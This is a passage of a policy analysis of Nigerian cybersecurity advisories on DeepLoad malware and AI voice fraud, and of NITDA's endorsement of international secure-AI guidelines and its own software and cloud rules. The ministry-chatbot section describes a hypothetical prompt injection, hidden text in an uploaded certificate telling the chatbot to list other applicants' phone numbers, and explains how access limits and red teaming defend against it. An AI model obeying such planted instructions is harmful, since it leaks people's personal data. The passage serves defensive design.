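CERRT.ng cited "confirmed active targeting of Nigerian entities" as a reason to act immediately. None of the news reports gives a victim, a number of infections, a date or the source of the confirmation. ReliaQuest did not name any country. ngCERT wrote of infections that threaten systems "nationwide", but it gave no Nigerian case either, and its four references are all to foreign companies and publications.

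CERRT.ng may have had evidence that it couldn't share. It promises confidentiality to organisations that report incidents, and a bank would not want to be named in a public warning. But the team could have said how many infections it knew of, or mentioned one infected computer at an unnamed agency. The technical details also give reason for doubt, because all those in the news reports had already appeared in ReliaQuest's report, including the three malicious web addresses that CERRT.ng told organisations to block. If the team had examined an infected computer in Nigeria, it might have been expected to find something that ReliaQuest hadn't.

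Azubuike and allAfrica both mention the advisory alongside recent attacks on Nigerian institutions, including the Corporate Affairs Commission, which shut its website from 17 to 20 April after reports that intruders had copied about 25 million documents. Neither links DeepLoad to any of those attacks.

The claim has since spread to a monitor that collects news about harm from AI, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In the OECD's *AI-Powered DeepLoad Malware Targets Nigerian Institutions* (2026), an AI-generated assessment classifies DeepLoad as an incident, meaning that harm has occurred, because the advisory "details realized harms". According to news accounts, however, CERRT.ng listed only what an infection could do, such as exposing bank accounts and mobile money. A count of AI incidents in Nigeria based on the monitor will therefore include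 one that nobody has documented.

Other Nigerian teams have been more precise about whether a threat had reached Nigeria. In November 2025, ngCERT described an infection by malware called M0yv as "detected in Nigeria's cyberspace". In autumn 2026, NCC-CSIRT warned about a password stealer for Apple computers that also spreads through ClickFix, and said it had not established that any Nigerian organisation was affected. CERRT.ng could easily have included a similar sentence without making its advice less useful.

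### Comparing the two advisories

| | ngCERT | CERRT.ng |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Probably April 2026 | 6 May 2026 |
| Readers | Organisations and individuals, but nearly all the steps need IT staff | Organisations and individuals, with steps for both |
| Role of AI | "AI-generated obfuscation" | "AI-powered" |
| Technical detail | How the malware hides, digital fingerprints of its files, three web addresses | A short description and the same three web addresses |
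| Steps in both | Never paste commands from a website; log commands; look for the hidden WMI instruction; block the addresses | The same |
| Further steps | Install updates; monitor how programs behave; divide up networks; distrust USB drives from infected computers | Change passwords from a clean device; use two-factor authentication; don't save banking passwords in the browser; disconnect infected computers |
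| Reporting | No instruction | To NITDA within 72 hours |

ngCERT gave technicians more to work with, and its description of AI's role was closer to the research, although it too presented a likelihood as a fact. But it never told victims to change their passwords. That is a serious omission for malware whose purpose is to steal them, and ReliaQuest had recommended it prominently. ngCERT also advised installing updates to close the "vulnerabilities used for initial infection". Updates are sensible in general, but ClickFix doesn't need a flaw in Windows, because the user runs the command.

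CERRT.ng's first instruction, never to paste commands from a website into your computer, was the best in either document. The team added that legitimate software never requires this. That isn't quite true, since programmers install some genuine tools that way, but the rule is excellent for a clerk or a shopkeeper. The advice to change passwords from a clean device was also right, because the malware would capture any new password typed on the infected one. Victims should also sign out of all their accounts, because DeepLoad can steal the data that keeps a browser signed in, which may let an attacker in without the password or the second authentication step.

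The advice about USB drives was weaker. CERRT.ng told people to scan them with antivirus software, but DeepLoad is designed to get past antivirus scans, so a clean result offers limited reassurance. ngCERT's approach of treating any drive from a suspect computer as infected is safer.

CERRT.ng told victims to report to NITDA within 72 hours "as required by law". But the law requires the report to reach ngCERT, so a bank that told only NITDA could miss its deadline while believing it had complied.

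### Were two warnings worthwhile?

The second warning can be criticised for repeating work, since both teams drew on the same foreign research and the one that published later added no known facts about Nigeria. The two notices also gave different instructions, so an organisation that may already have an infected computer has to work out which to follow. An IT manager would need to read both, because only CERRT.ng's included advice to change passwords and only ngCERT's included the file fingerprints.

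Few shopkeepers will read a notice about "APC injection", a term in ngCERT's text. CERRT.ng's warning used plainer language, and several news outlets printed sentences from it. A plain version for the public is useful even if it contains nothing new, and it takes little time to write once someone else has done the technical work.

The second argument is better, but it supports a division of labour that the teams didn't really follow. In its advisory, CERRT.ng also told organisations to log commands and search for WMI instructions, which would mean nothing to most of the public. It would have been more useful if ngCERT had published one complete technical notice and CERRT.ng had followed within a few days with a short public version that linked to it.

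A link would also have protected readers from copying errors. allAfrica misprinted two of the three web addresses, so a technician who relied on its article would have blocked the wrong ones. Condia turned the most important instruction into "Never paste a command into your website".

### Cloned voices and other AI-assisted fraud

NITDA had warned about criminals' use of AI before DeepLoad. In December 2023, it said attackers were using AI to research victims and write personalised phishing messages, which trick people into giving up private information, according to *NITDA cautions Nigerians as phishing attacks spike globally with AI* (Akintaro, 2023). ITEdgeNews reported that NITDA's director-general, Abdullahi, spoke publicly about AI-driven threats in April 2026, though that was apparently not a CERRT.ng advisory.

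The clearest Nigerian advisory on cloned voices comes from NCC-CSIRT (2026), which alerted telecoms companies to fake voice calls, phishing emails and impersonation scams made with AI. It cited Bayer, the German pharmaceutical company, whose employees recognised and stopped a fake-voice attack that targeted a senior executive. It is unclear whether CERRT.ng has issued anything similar for the public.

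Nigerians have faced this kind of fraud. In November 2025, George Akume, the Secretary to the Government of the Federation, said that criminals had cloned his voice to offer people seats on government boards. They asked for between 5 million and 15 million naira to process each appointment, according to The Meteor's *Akume Fraudsters Cloned My Voice to Scam Nigerians*. TheCable described a woman named Adeola who nearly gave verification codes to a caller with her uncle's voice. She became suspicious only when the caller spoke to her harshly, which her uncle would never have done.

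"AI-powered" would fairly describe these scams, because the imitation is what deceives the victim. The best defence is to hang up and call the person back on a number you already have. CERRT.ng could fit that advice into one post on X, and people could follow it without technical knowledge.

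## NITDA's endorsement of international guidelines for secure AI

CERRT.ng's AI advisories help people who already face a flawed product or a dangerous program. NITDA has also endorsed *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which advises people who build AI systems so that fewer flaws reach the public. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the work and developed the text with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidelines appeared on 27 November 2023.

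23 agencies from 18 countries, including those two, endorsed the guidelines, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023). NITDA is the only African agency on the list in NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. Nigeria had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in Britain earlier that month, which may explain how NITDA became involved. NITDA regulates IT, whereas most of the other signatories are cybersecurity or intelligence agencies. ONSA did not endorse the guidelines.

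Seventeen companies and research organisations contributed to the guidelines. They include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, which make the four chatbots CERRT.ng named in its October 2026 advisory.

### The four stages

The guidelines cover machine learning, meaning software that learns patterns from data instead of following human-written rules. CISA stressed that they apply to all such systems, not only the most advanced models. The "provider" is responsible for nearly all the work. A footnote defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The agencies reason that users can rarely see enough of a system to judge its risks, so the provider should deal with the risks it can and warn users about the rest.

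In the first stage, secure design, the provider should check that AI suits the task, then work out how someone might attack the system and what would happen if the model misbehaved. If the model can take actions, such as changing files, developers should restrict which ones. This is probably the most useful advice in the document, because such restrictions limit the damage from prompt injection, a threat the agencies named two years before CERRT.ng's ChatGPT advisory.

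During development, the provider should hold suppliers of models and data to the same standards as its other software suppliers, and have an alternative ready for critical systems. Developers should record where the training data came from, what the system is for and what standing instructions they gave the model.

Before deployment, the provider should have testers attack the system as a criminal would, a practice called red teaming. It should train its incident responders to handle problems with AI, and make the safest settings the default. Customers should get good audit logs at no extra charge so they can investigate problems.

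Under the guidelines, the provider of a running system should monitor its inputs and outputs, install updates automatically, and test major changes to the model as if they were new versions. It should also let outside researchers look for flaws, and share what it learns. This makes updating the provider's job, so CERRT.ng's advice that ChatGPT users patch GPT-5 fits badly with the guidelines NITDA had endorsed.

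### Criticism of the guidelines

The guidelines are voluntary. Nobody checks whether a provider follows them, there is no penalty for ignoring them, and NITDA's endorsement did not make them Nigerian law.

In TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say*, Chris Hughes of the security company Endor Labs, who was also a fellow at CISA, said the biggest problem was that suppliers could choose not to follow the guidelines. He added that they had little to offer organisations that already had decent security. Joseph Thacker, a researcher at AppOmni, liked the focus on AI but found the text "still pretty vague in applications of practical actions". SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the guidelines a collection of common-sense suggestions that repeated old security advice. In Nigeria,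 Lagos Metropolitan noted that they didn't cover how companies acquire their training data or whether a use of AI is ethical.

Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, argued that countries needed a common understanding of the risks and that security should not be "a postscript to development". Developers who leave security until the end may have to redesign the whole system. In an NCSC blog post, *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W said that NCSC and CISA would review the text regularly and wanted to hear how people had used it.

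Hughes is right that voluntary advice does little when a provider is in a hurry and security costs money. But 18 countries with very different laws would have struggled to agree on anything binding. Thacker's complaint is somewhat weaker now that the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* builds on the guidelines. Basic advice is also more useful in Nigeria than Hughes allows, since NITDA still had to tell ministries to keep backups in April 2026.

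Joseph Carson of the security company Delinea hoped that governments would endorse the guidelines, apply them and eventually turn them into regulation. NITDA has endorsed them, but its record on applying them and turning them into regulation is mixed.

### CERRT.ng's role

The guidelines name NITDA, not CERRT.ng. Chile's signatory was its government's incident response team, so such teams could evidently sign in their own name. No known Nigerian document gives CERRT.ng a role in applying the guidelines.

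Two of the recommendations match work CERRT.ng already does. One is that providers should have a plan for AI incidents, which the team could help ministries write. The other is that providers should share what they learn from flaws, and the team's advisories would be an obvious way to do so.

### A ministry launches a chatbot

Suppose the education ministry wants a chatbot to answer questions about scholarships. It hires a software company in Lagos, which builds the chatbot on a foreign company's model, connects it to the ministry's database and puts the ministry's name on it. Applicants can upload documents and ask how their applications are going.

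Because of that name, the ministry is the provider, although it wrote none of the code. The software company has responsibilities too, since the agencies expect anyone who supplies part of an AI system to protect the people who use it. But the guidelines don't divide the tasks between a client and its contractor, so the ministry should do that in the contract.

The ministry should first ask whether it needs AI. A web page of common questions and answers would be enough for many applicants, and users can't manipulate it by what they type. If the ministry still wants a chatbot, it should check the foreign company's security, decide which records the chatbot needs and plan for a leak. It should also tell applicants what the chatbot may get wrong and where their messages go.

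The developer's most important job is to limit what the chatbot can reach. An applicant might upload a certificate containing hidden text instructing the chatbot to list other applicants' phone numbers. If the chatbot can search the whole database, it may do so. If applicants must log in and the database releases only the logged-in applicant's record, the chatbot can't reveal anyone else's number. The developer should try attacks like this before launch, keep logs, and record which model and instructions it used.

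Before launch, CERRT.ng could audit the website around the chatbot but not test the model. Most of its help would come after a leak, when it could study the logs, help the ministry fix the fault and warn other ministries that use the same software. It could not recover the leaked phone numbers. If the developer had kept no logs, the team might never learn whose numbers had leaked, and it could only advise the ministry to take the chatbot offline.

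### NITDA's software rules

In 2026 NITDA wrote the *National Software Development Guideline*, which would make some of this compulsory. NITDA's director-general, Abdullahi, signed it on 14 July. Its definition of "software" includes AI systems, so the scholarship chatbot would have to comply.

Developers must protect software against the ten main weaknesses listed by OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security standards, and meet a fuller OWASP standard. The software must log all user actions and system events in a form that reveals tampering, which would make CERRT.ng's work after a leak much easier. Developers must also document how they find and fix vulnerabilities, and include reports of penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the software.

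The requirements specific to AI are much less detailed. AI systems need "additional safeguards, transparency measures, and governance controls appropriate to their use", but NITDA does not list any. The guideline does not mention prompt injection, tampering with training data or the 2023 guidelines. A developer could secure the login page and keep thorough logs without testing how the chatbot responds to hidden instructions.

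A companion document, NITDA's *National Software Testing Guideline* (2026), requires a NITDA-licensed independent organisation to test and certify software before anyone uses it. Security tests are stricter for riskier systems. The guideline mentions AI only as one of the subjects on which NITDA may require additional testing.

The testing guideline requires software to get a new certificate after any change that "materially affects the software's risk profile". The company that supplies a chatbot's model may replace it with a newer one, which may make the chatbot vulnerable to tricks that didn't work before. NITDA should make clear that replacing the model counts as such a change.

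Both software guidelines apply to all software used in Nigeria, and a breach of the testing guideline violates the NITDA Act, but NITDA cannot have every program tested. Its power is mainly over public bodies, which need its approval, called IT Project Clearance, for their IT projects. NITDA issued the *Guidelines for Clearance of Information Technology Projects by Federal Public Institutions* (2026) with the procurement bureau and the Auditor-General's office, and compliance with both software guidelines will be a condition of clearance. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) reports that the previous clearance rules covered AI systems worth 10 million naira or more. If that threshold still applies, a cheaper chatbot could avoid the check.

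Neither software guideline appears to have taken effect as of early December 2026, because each starts on a date that NITDA has apparently not yet announced. *NITDA sets Q2 2027 deadline for mandatory government software testing* (Riliwan, 2026) reported that enforcement would begin in the second quarter of 2027, after NITDA had accredited the testing organisations. Until then, the education ministry could launch its chatbot without a certificate.

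### The cloud rules and the missing AI code

AI security duties for cloud companies should arrive sooner. ITEdgeNews reported that NITDA's sovereign cloud initiative, which is meant to keep sensitive government data under Nigerian control, consists of four regulatory instruments. Two of them, the *National Cloud Computing Guideline 2026* and the *National Cloud Technical Guideline 2026*, are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

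Section 11.6 of the technical guideline requires companies that run AI for government or regulated industries to have "appropriate" measures for security, monitoring, incident response and auditing, but NITDA does not define "appropriate". These duties resemble those in the later stages of the 2023 guidelines. The companies should also follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, where relevant. NITDA can warn companies that break the cloud rules, suspend them from its list of approved suppliers or make them recertify.

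Cloud companies must report a security breach to the affected institution and to NITDA within 72 hours, and to the NDPC if it involves personal data. The reporting procedure mentions neither CERRT.ng nor ngCERT, though NITDA would presumably pass reports to CERRT.ng, its own team. The 72 hours start when the company confirms the breach, not when it first notices something wrong, so a slow investigation could delay CERRT.ng's help by days.

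The binding rules closest to the 2023 guidelines are in the NDPC's directive implementing the Data Protection Act. Since September 2025, organisations that use AI to process personal data have had to build in safeguards, test their tools in low-risk settings, monitor them after launch and stop using them if they cannot reduce the risks enough. These duties, which Buza and Taha describe, would cover the scholarship chatbot today, but their purpose is to protect personal data, not to secure AI systems in general.

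NITDA's AI Code of Practice has made less visible progress. TechDigest's *Code of Practice For ChatGPT, Others will soon be ready* reported that NITDA had begun drafting it. Hadiza Umar, the agency's spokesperson, told the Daily Record that Nigeria could not adopt the European and American codes because its situation was different, but could learn from them. In April 2026, NITDA's web page of draft regulations listed cloud and network documents but no AI code. Until a text is published, people outside the agency cannot tell whether the code will contain any security duties. The 2023 guidelines would be a good starting point, since NITDA has already endorsed them and would mainly need to add who is responsible for what in Nigeria.

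### Later international guidance

No Nigerian agency is known to have joined further international guidance on AI security in 2025 or 2026. Buza and Taha's survey of Nigeria's AI commitments, current to July 2026, lists none, but this is weak evidence because the survey omits even the 2023 guidelines. It does list a statement by the NDPC and 60 other data protection authorities on AI-generated images of real people made without their consent, which mainly concerns privacy.

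Other signatories have continued to work on AI security. NCSC New Zealand's page about the original text, *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), links to separate guidance on protecting the data that AI systems use and on deploying the systems securely. NITDA has reason to take an interest, since Abdullahi has named attacks on AI systems as one of his two main concerns about AI and cybersecurity, according to IT Pulse. It could recommend the newer guidance to ministries without having signed it.
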